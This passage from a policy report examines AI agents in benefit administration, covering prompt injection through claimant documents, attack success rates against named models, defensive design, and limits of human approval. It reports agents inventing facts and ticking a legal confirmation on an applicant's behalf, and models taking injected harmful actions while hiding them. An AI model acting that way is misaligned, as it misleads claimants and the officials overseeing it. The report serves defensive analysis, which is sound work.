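The agents were even worse at recording what the user needed. The best agent, GPT-5.4, searched with exactly the right details in only 38.75% of conversations. An agent can leave out a requirement and still find the right food pantry by luck. Such luck would help less in an eligibility determination, where the result depends on the recorded facts.

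Claimants contradict themselves for ordinary reasons. Nadia Brooks might say that she works 30 hours a week and later say 15, because her employer has just cut her shifts. A good interviewer asks which figure is current. The eight-turn limit probably explains some of the failures. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.7 turns with users who contradicted themselves, so it may have run out of turns before it could ask.

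Several of these models are out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek has released V4.1 Flash, and GPT-4.1-mini was already old and small when Li and colleagues tested it. They tested no Claude or Gemini model. Current models would probably score higher, but the gap between results for clear and contradictory users is so large that an agency should measure it again before letting an agent record a claimant's facts.

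### Agents that fill in SNAP applications

Propel, a company that makes an app for people on SNAP, tested two consumer agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, on the real online application forms of California and Florida without submitting them. *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes what the agents did with a simple invented case, a single woman with no income, $1,000 in monthly rent and $5,000 in the bank.

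Both agents found the right website and programme. Claude also noticed that the balance on a bank statement differed from the one on the form, which could have delayed the claim. The applicant's phone number had one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits without asking her, although Claude had recognized the problem. ChatGPT wrote that she had no Social Security number and would provide it later, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one, but she had told them neither of these things. Both ticked a box to confirm that she had read a legal statement. Neither could finish an application within an hour without help.

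In a real case, the wrong phone number could make her miss her interview and lose the claim. The false statement about her Social Security number would be in her name.

Propel calls this an exploratory test and gives no error rate. It doesn't name the models behind the two products, and both companies have since released newer ones. Better models will probably stop getting stuck on drop-down menus. But whether an agent guesses when a fact is missing depends on its instructions as well as its model, and an agency's own agent could have the same fault. An agency can test for this by giving its agent files with facts removed and counting how often it asks for the missing fact or makes one up.

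### Why general benchmarks don't settle the question

A vendor might cite high scores on well-known agent benchmarks. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,304 benchmark papers to see what governments can learn from such scores. They looked for tests that follow a whole process of connected tasks, use realistic public sector tasks, and report both cost and fairness, meaning whether a system works equally well for different groups of people.

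No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness, and just one reported both fairness and cost. Eight benchmarks tested whole processes specific to the public sector, covering courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits.

The researchers used a language model to label the papers, and its labels differed fairly often from those of human experts on what counts as a whole process. In the sample that both labelled, the experts labelled 23.5% of papers as relevant to the public sector and the model 15.2%, so the count of eight may be too low. The main conclusion is more reliable, because a benchmark had to report cost and fairness to meet every criterion, and almost none did.

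The missing fairness results matter most for benefits. An agent that reads 98% of payslips correctly could make nearly all its errors on handwritten notes from small employers. The same cleaners and farm workers would then have trouble at every renewal, and the average accuracy would not reveal it.

### Claimants' own agents

Agents could also help people who qualify for benefits but give up on the paperwork. If agents make applying almost effortless, agencies will receive more applications, including low-quality ones. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service.

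Researchers collected 84 possible cases of AI-related surges from 11 jurisdictions, including nine cases in benefits and social protection. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves, so agents that complete whole applications do not yet explain the surges. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters there ran to over 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people have tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Computer Weekly reports that appeals over British benefits have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022.

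This evidence does not prove that AI caused the increases. Schmitz and colleagues included only surges that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. SNAP enrolment fell, which gives no sign of a surge in applications, but enrolment figures leave out applications that states refused.

In 2015 the tax software TurboTax began automatically faxing SNAP applications to states for its users, with its maker, Intuit, listed as their representative. Some applications contained only symbols, and Intuit shut the service down by the end of January, according to Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*.

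SNAP agencies have little capacity to handle a surge in applications. An AI agent can complete the form, but a public employee still has to interview the applicant, and *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a court case in which call centres and thinly staffed offices were already overwhelmed. Agencies can hire more staff, but this takes time and now costs states more. They can also make applying harder, for example by requiring an in-person visit, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that such measures disproportionately deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. A third option is to process claims with AI, which governments had begun to do in 21 of the 84 cases, usually for a single step.

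More applications from eligible people are a success for a food aid programme. But a surge also strongly tempts agencies to automate refusals, because refusing incomplete forms is the quickest way to clear a queue. Many of those forms would come from eligible people whose agent made a mistake.

Propel proposes that agents identify the applications they help with, leave legal statements for the claimant to read, and have the claimant review every answer that could affect eligibility. Agencies should also have the interviewer confirm the household, income and contact details directly with the claimant, because if one AI system fills in a form and another reads it, an invented answer can reach the decision before any person has seen it.

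## Prompt injection: how a document can steer an agent

An agent that checks benefit claims spends much of its time reading files from outsiders. Nadia Brooks uploads her payslips, her landlord confirms the rent, and her employer answers questions about her hours. Any of them could add text that changes what the agent does. Text placed in material that an AI system reads is a prompt injection if the system treats it as an instruction or is misled by it.

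### Why a model can mistake a document for an instruction

A benefit agent's language model receives the agency's instructions and the words on a payslip as one long text. The instructions come first, and might tell the model to find the gross pay and compare it with wage records. The model then predicts what text should come next. It has no built-in boundary between the instructions and the payslip, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). The article gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview.

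Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the text a user types, so that the database never treats that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can train a model to prioritize the agency's instructions, or mark the payslip as data, but the model still processes both as text and can confuse them. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

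A program with fixed rules would reject a sentence in a field meant for a number. An agent is useful because it can understand a letter about irregular wages, but the same ability lets it act on any instructions the letter contains.

A benefit agency has to accept evidence from anyone who applies and keep it for years, whereas a company can limit its agent to files from its own staff. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a warning from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security that injected text can persist in stored data and affect later sessions. A letter that has no effect when an agent files it could therefore cause harm at renewal, when an agent with more permissions reads it.

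Agencies that don't use AI agents still have some exposure to prompt injection. When a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarize a letter, the letter's author can manipulate the summary. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

### Who could gain

Four kinds of sender would have a motive:

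- **A claimant** may want the agent to approve the claim or record a lower income.
- **An organized fraudster** may want it to send other people's payments to a new account, and can try the same method on thousands of claims.
- **An employer** contesting an unemployment claim may want it to record that the worker quit, since claims by former staff can raise the employer's unemployment taxes.
- **A hostile relative** may want to cut off the claimant's money, for example with a letter that leads the agent to record that she has moved out of the area, one of the grounds for ending SNAP without individual notice.

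The last three would harm a claimant who may never see the document. A claimant could also submit an injected file unknowingly, for instance by using a letter template downloaded from a website, if the template contains hidden text.

These cases are hypothetical. The real incidents and demonstrations that researchers cite involve chatbots, coding tools, office software and academic peer review. None is an attack on a benefit agency. The closest field evidence comes from job applications.

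### Hidden text in real résumés

Recruiters also use AI to read files from people with a stake in the outcome. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés that the recruitment software company hireEZ had collected between July 2019 and December 2025. They used a detector to find text that software could extract but a person could not see, such as white letters on a white page, and then a language model to judge whether the hidden passages were an attempt to manipulate the screening.

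The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Based on manual checks, the researchers estimated that 86% of its flags were correct, which would lower the share to about 0.9%. The true share could also be higher, because the detector may have missed some hidden text. The researchers found none in 100 résumés that their detectors had passed, but that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 1 or 2%. In the dataset that covers the whole period, the flagged share was 0.6 to 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

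In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text only added information, such as extra skills or invented experience. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before AI screening was common, to fool keyword searches. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the AI.

The equivalent in a benefit claim would be a payslip on which a caseworker sees $900 but software reads $400. An agent that ignored every instruction in the file would still record the wrong income. General-purpose detectors are poor at finding this kind of injection because most look for suspicious commands. Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained injections. One found seven of the 100 and another found five. The third found 87 but also flagged nearly all the honest résumés.

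An agency cannot assume that 1% of its files would contain hidden text. Job applicants compete for a few places, so a small advantage helps, whereas everyone who meets the SNAP rules qualifies. A claimant who lies also risks disqualification or prosecution, while a job applicant mainly risks losing the job. Both differences suggest that claimants would try this less often. But benefit payments attract organized thieves, who have little reason to tamper with a résumé.

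The résumé study also counts attempts without measuring whether they worked. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such attempts work in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They gave a model ten invented résumés with identical experience and added one sentence of praise, but no new qualifications, to one of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up about four places on average, and GPT-4o-mini less than one. An eligibility determination does not rank people, and better models are now available. But some eligibility questions require judgement, such as whether Nadia's brother shares her meals, and a confident sentence could change the answer.

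### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, an AI security firm, ran a public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

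These rates overstate the risk to a benefit agency in one respect, because the attackers could read the conversation that led up to their attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. A claimant would not have this information, and Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound. However, the rates also understate the risk because they usually exclude harmful actions that the agent revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. An agency would want to prevent all of these actions, since it may never recover a misdirected payment even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

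Later results vary widely, and the tests use different attacks and tasks. The table draws on The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and VentureBeat.

| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
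| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Instructions hidden in content | 2.9% to 3.8% on average |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Opus 5 did much better than Anthropic's earlier models, and both companies have since released newer models. But the setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but often failed when it had to click and type through a graphical interface, where added safeguards reduced its failure rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Many benefit agencies run old eligibility systems, and an agent that operated one through its screens would be closer to the graphical setting.

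A newer model is not always safer either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of its runs, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

The most encouraging results come from tests with known attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests 11 downloadable models with one fixed message made to look as if it came from the user. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never followed the message, while Inkling 1T followed it in up to 45% of runs. Reflection AI warns that a score of 0% does not mean a zero failure rate, because a real attacker can adapt the message.

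Adaptive attackers find more weaknesses. When Gray Swan tested Reflection AI's model, Beam, with an automated attacker that could try up to 200 times per scenario, single attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts eventually succeeded in most scenarios in several kinds of test, including prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI tool that outperformed human attackers on the competition's scenarios. OpenAI uses it to find faults before release, but criminals could build one too.

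### What a 0.5% success rate means over many attempts

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but a benefit agency handles a large number of documents. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success:

- Expected successes: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5
- Chance of at least one: 1 − 0.995<sup>1,000</sup> = 99.3%

Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists a document once will probably resist it again, and an attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it. In the competition, one template worked with only small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. In the table, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time per attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time within 10 tries and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others.

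When attempts tend to succeed or fail together, it is less likely that any succeed, but the damage can be much greater if they do. In an extreme case, 1,000 people submit the same text from a website, and it has a 0.5% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The expected number of successes is still five, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. An agency that uses one AI agent for its whole caseload faces this risk, whereas hundreds of caseworkers are unlikely to all be fooled by the same letter.

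An agency can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how often someone can resubmit a document. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures can give a warning. These measures help less if the agent runs on a commercial model, because an attacker can practise on the same model elsewhere.

### What the security agencies advise

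David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Nadia's employer cannot change her payment record, but an agent with access to the payment system can. If the employer sends a letter that steers the agent, the employer can use the agent's access to change the record.

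David C advises agencies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what a misled system can do. The post endorses a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Nadia may report her wages but not approve her own claim, so an agent reading her letter should be able to record what she reported but not approve the claim. An agent reading a letter from her employer should be able to record the leaving date it gives but not end her benefits. David C writes that if an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

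On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released joint guidance on AI agents with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the full text, advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this would rule out most benefit work, because a claimant's file contains details of wages, health and family. But the guidance also sets out controls for high-impact actions, so the six agencies evidently expect some organizations to use agents for riskier tasks.

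One scenario is close to benefit delivery. An organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.

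The agencies recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and checking those permissions at every request. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators to decide which actions those are. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, text in a document may lead it to conclude that none is needed.

### Defences inside the model

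An agency can tell its agent to treat documents as data, not instructions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this on four models that screened résumés. Clearly separating the résumé from the instructions and stating who could change the screening rules cut compliance with requests hidden in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. In Reflection AI's tests, a short written policy cut Inkling 1T's worst result from 45.4% to 4.6%. Anthropic reported that added safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in a web browser from 8.0% to 1.4%.

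These measures are easy to adopt and worth having, but some attacks still get through, and the measures don't address false data. Reflection AI's policy tells the agent to ignore instructions in documents but lets it use "data values" from them, which it needs to do its job. Those values can include a false wage or account number, so the strongest protections are outside the model.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

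The joint guidance recommends splitting an agent system into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In a benefit agency, the Reader could open Nadia's payslip but could not access her case record or the payment system. It would fill in a fixed form with the employer's name, the pay period and the gross pay. Ordinary software would check that each entry had the right format, such as two dates for the pay period and a number for the gross pay. The Actuator would receive only the completed form, so a command hidden in the payslip could not reach it. If the form had a box for free comments, the command could pass through, so every entry needs a strict format.

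David C credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design, in 2025.

This design makes the agent less useful, because much of an agent's value is in reading an unusual letter and choosing what to do next. A letter about irregular wages, for example, may not fit the form. The Reader can send such letters to a caseworker. The agency then saves less time than it hoped, but the person who wrote the letter cannot choose the agent's next step.

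Splitting the roles also does not stop a false figure from reaching the form. If the hidden text changes $900 to $400, the form will contain $400, which is a valid entry.

### Fixed limits and independent checks

Ordinary software should control what the agent can do, whatever text the agent has read. It could restrict the agent to one claimant's file at a time, block any benefit amount that the rules program did not calculate, and require a person's approval before sending several claimants' payments to the same new account. It could also cap daily address changes to limit the damage if one attack worked on many files. The joint guidance adds that agents should not be able to write to their own logs, since a misled agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

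To catch false figures, an agency must compare the document with a source the sender does not control. The six agencies recommend confirming critical facts against multiple sources. For a payslip, the agency could check wage records or contact the employer using contact details it already has. A payslip and a supporting letter in the same upload do not count as two sources, because one person may have made both.

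The guidance also suggests having several agents check one another's work. This would catch random mistakes, but it is less effective against injection if the agents all read the same document. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them also worked on each of the other models.

Independent records have their own faults. Michigan and Brazil both harmed honest people by relying on incomplete or averaged data, and informal workers often have no official record to compare. An agency should therefore ask the claimant about a mismatch. It can check for hidden text by comparing the page as a person sees it with the text that software extracts. The detector that Zhang and colleagues used cost about a hundredth of a cent per file, but some of its false alarms came from watermark fragments and decorative text. A claimant may also not know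 that a template contained hidden words, so the agency should ask about hidden text too.

### Confirming new bank details through another channel

A change of bank account needs its own check because wage records cannot show which account belongs to a claimant. The agency should contact the claimant through a phone number or address it had before the request arrived. If the agent uses the number in the request letter, it may reach a thief. A request to send a replacement benefit card to a new address carries the same risk.

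People should not be left without money while the agency confirms a change. It can keep paying the old account until then, unless that account has closed. Some claimants have lost their old phone or moved. A woman who has left a violent partner may have changed her account, number and address in the same week, and calling the old number could alert him. She needs a way to prove her identity to a caseworker, in person or by video, and an official should approve the change in any case.

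### Why an approver can be misled too

A person's approval may not protect against prompt injection if the approver sees only the agent's summary, because the attacker may have misled the agent that wrote it. In one competition scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looked normal, so the user had no reason to look further.

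The same could happen to Nadia if her former partner sent the agency a letter with hidden text that made the agent leave her latest payslip out of the case summary. The official could then read that she had provided no proof of income and approve ending her benefits. People tend to accept a machine's advice too readily (automation bias), but even a careful official could make this mistake because the summary wouldn't mention the payslip.

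A model's stated reasons are not reliable protection against prompt injection. Roy and colleagues found that successful attacks could make a model's decision inconsistent with its assessment of the candidate or its stated reasons, and that such inconsistencies also occurred when the decision had not changed. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested a similar risk in AI-written compliance reports. Injected documents distorted the reports in 10.7% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 and in more than 83% of those on three small open models.

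Dziemian and colleagues point out that agents' full logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The approval screen should therefore be short, and it should not depend on the agent's account. Ordinary software can list every document in the file, including any that the agent left out, and show the record before and after the proposed change. Each figure should appear beside an image of the original page and the result of the independent check. In Nadia's case, the list would include the missing payslip, and the official could open it before deciding.

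## Whether human approval catches mistakes

A good approval screen helps an official notice mistakes only if the official checks for them. Two randomised trials published in 2026 tested how people who work on benefits use AI advice. Caseworkers at Los Angeles charities often followed wrong advice on questions they could have answered themselves. Agency staff in Colorado edited AI drafts carefully, but the drafts did not make them faster or improve their work.

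### Wrong advice on SNAP questions

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) recruited 125 charity caseworkers, who help people apply for SNAP and other benefits but cannot decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions came from mistakes that auditors often find in SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed the correct answer to each.

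The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group that saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion with each question, which appeared as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, so they could set the number of wrong ones anywhere from none to 21 out of 45. This makes the results useful for judging chatbots better than those of 2025.

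| Advice shown | Caseworkers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 76.3% |

The best chatbot advice raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, give or take about six. But a caseworker who copied that advice would have scored at least 96%, so they were ignoring a lot of correct advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly.

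Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice on the 35 questions for which they had a realistic wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these questions right without advice, 73% with a correct suggestion, and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, which the control group mostly got right. It cut accuracy on those questions by about two-thirds.

The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They reported following about 70% of the chatbots' suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

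An approver who agrees out of habit is poor at catching mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 30 of them wrong, and an official rejects 30% of all the decisions without being able to tell which are wrong. On average, the official will catch 9 errors and reject 291 correct decisions.

The trial probably understates how well a benefit official would do. An official who handles only SNAP knows the rules better than these caseworkers, only 4% of whom called themselves very familiar with the material. The researchers also asked participants not to look anything up, and used the most plausible wrong suggestions available. A caseworker who distrusted a suggestion but picked another wrong option was counted as wrong, so people may have doubted more than 18.5% of the bad advice. But officials with a backlog may be more hurried than the volunteers, who took a median of 37 seconds per question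 with advice and 38 without. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

### AI drafts in Colorado's unemployment agency

When someone quits a job and claims unemployment pay, the agency has to find out why they quit. The caseworkers who decide these claims often send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to build a tool that suggests topics to ask about and drafts the questions.

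Eight caseworkers tested the tool on 200 past claims. They worked through ten claims a week, using the tool every other week. Four caseworkers handled each claim, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts in total. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight caseworkers called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Editing took up the time that the first draft had saved, especially in complicated cases. The questionnaires grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, and the reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

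The tool looked much better against the agency's past records. Across 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred its unedited drafts 54% of the time and the questions staff had originally sent 31% of the time. With so few comparisons, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally good. Reviewers also preferred what caseworkers wrote in the trial without AI to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. Those caseworkers were volunteers who may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog, and knew that someone would check their work. An agency that compared only its results before and after buying the tool might have credited the AI with an improvement that staff could make without it.

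Magesh and colleagues found little sign that staff trusted the tool too much. Staff sent its draft questions unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded one, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions. So people can improve AI output when they know the subject and have time. However, the researchers did not plant errors to test whether staff would catch them, and asking a clumsy question does less damage than wrongly refusing a claim. They also did not measure whether the tool led to better decisions on claims.

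Two caseworkers said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and both wrote better questions with it. Their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', so the tool might help new staff most, but two people are far too few to establish that.

The tool ran on a small version of Meta's Llama 3 because the claims data could not leave the agency's systems. A current model would probably write better drafts, but it might not save more time if staff still felt they had to check every line.

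### Automation bias outside the two trials

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's advice too readily, and it can also make them miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, an official might overlook Nadia Brooks's urgent claim because the agent had not marked it as urgent.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) collects evidence of this bias from several fields. For example, police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Studies have found that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that prescribing errors rose by 56.9% in an experiment when software wrongly warned that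 a drug was unsuitable.

Agudo and colleagues also describe a system that Catalonia uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This is weaker evidence that officials miss mistakes than it seems, because the low success rate applies only to high-risk ratings, and officials may have been agreeing mostly with low-risk ones.

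In other studies, people resisted bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), cited by Green, found that staff in a Pennsylvania child welfare office overrode many erroneous risk scores. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies in which child welfare caseworkers knew their tools' limits and overrode wrong recommendations, or changed the information they entered to get a different result.

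Human disagreement with an AI tool is only useful if people disagree in the right cases. American judges often depart from risk scores, but Green reports that they tend to do so by detaining people whom the tool would release, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Dutch police officers in the experiment *‘Just like I thought’* followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Such officers can reject a faulty recommendation that seems odd to them, but they are unlikely to question one that confirms a prejudice. An official who already suspects a claimant of cheating may therefore be a poor choice to review an AI agent's fraud flag about her.

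### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, and an agency can get around these by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Fourteen stress human discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

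His first argument is that people cannot do what these policies require. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it expects the algorithm to outperform staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can also be harder than making one.

His second argument is that the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and shift blame from the agency to the reviewer when a system harms someone. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and disciplined the officers, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it only a "second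 opinion" that staff would check.

The welfare cases support much of this. Dutch officials reviewed every family the model selected but did not see why it had selected them. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that went to an investigator later proved wrong. Leaders in both places could say that a person was involved, but the worst faults were in rules that the reviewers had not written.

Green's argument is weaker for some of an AI agent's tasks. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check against a document. But an official can see in seconds whether a payslip shows $900 or $400. Approval should work better where the agent has to point to a fact on a page, and worst where it gives a score or an opinion about someone's honesty.

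Even a weak check can be worthwhile if rejecting the agent's proposal leaves a claimant's benefit in place. But the agency may mistake it for a strong one and remove other safeguards. Green also opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

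### Time, training, authority and early involvement

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept many of Green's findings but are more hopeful about oversight. They cite him as claiming that oversight improves outcomes, though he concludes nearly the opposite. But they say people will be a reliable part of accountability only if agencies give them the structures, tools and resources they need.

Agencies should give staff enough time to evaluate each AI decision, and add staff as the number of decisions grows. Reviewers should have the authority to change a result, and the agency should write down the limits of that authority, such as whether a reviewer can set a new number of care hours or only adjust the AI's figure within a margin. Managers should not reward speed. If reviewers cannot keep up, the agency should consider deciding in the claimant's favour by default, which would also give it a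 financial reason to hire enough reviewers.

Gosciak and colleagues want training to show staff examples of wrong AI decisions and teach them about automation bias, though they admit that nobody yet knows what good training looks like. A simple warning may help, according to the experimental paper *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. But Gosciak and colleagues cite other studies that found little benefit, and note that warnings can also make people distrust correct advice.

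Early involvement is their best answer to Green. They want caseworkers, claimants and claimants' advocates to take part while the agency is still deciding whether to use AI, and to stay involved once it is running. A claimant can tell at once that a wage record belongs to someone else. If the AI keeps underestimating the care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the system so that reviewers do not have to fix the same mistake repeatedly. Reviewers can do much less if they join after the agency has settled the rule, the data and the savings target.

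Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, like Green, want the agency to ask whether the tool belongs in the process before appointing anyone to check it. They disagree with Green mainly about how much the checking would improve if the people doing it had better support. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that there is little research on this, so an agency that relies on human approval will have to measure the results itself.

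### What reviewing a million decisions achieves

Suppose an AI agent makes one million decisions a year and 3% are wrong. Suppose also that officials spend ten minutes on each decision and catch half of the errors.

- Wrong decisions: 1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000
- Errors left after review: 30,000 × 0.5 = 15,000
- Review time: 1,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167,000 hours
- Staff needed, at 1,650 working hours a year: about 100

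The agency spends about 11 hours of staff time on each error it catches, and 15,000 people still get a wrong decision. This assumes that officials catch 50% of errors, which may be too high. The Los Angeles caseworkers corrected only 18.5% of wrong suggestions. If officials caught errors at that rate, 24,450 errors would remain and each one caught would take 30 hours.

Reviewing officials can also introduce errors. If they wrongly overturned 1.5% of the 970,000 correct decisions in this example, they would add almost as many errors as they removed. The harm would depend on the decision. If an official wrongly rejects a proposed termination, the agency keeps paying someone who no longer qualifies, whereas wrongly rejecting a grant leaves an eligible person without money. An official who is unsure should therefore be able to ask for more evidence without reversing the decision.

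A second reviewer would cut the remaining errors to 7,500 only if the two reviewers tended to miss different errors. If both relied on the same misleading summary, the second might catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

More accurate agents make it harder for the officials who review their decisions to stay alert. At ten minutes a case, an official reviews 45 cases in a working day, and one or two of them will be wrong. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.3%, the official would see a wrong decision about once every seven working days. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.7% of the time.

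It makes more sense to concentrate the same staff on the decisions that can do the most harm. If 150,000 of the million decisions were adverse actions, 100 officials could spend over an hour on each. That is enough time to phone the claimant, and a call would probably catch more errors than ten minutes of reading.

### What makes approval real

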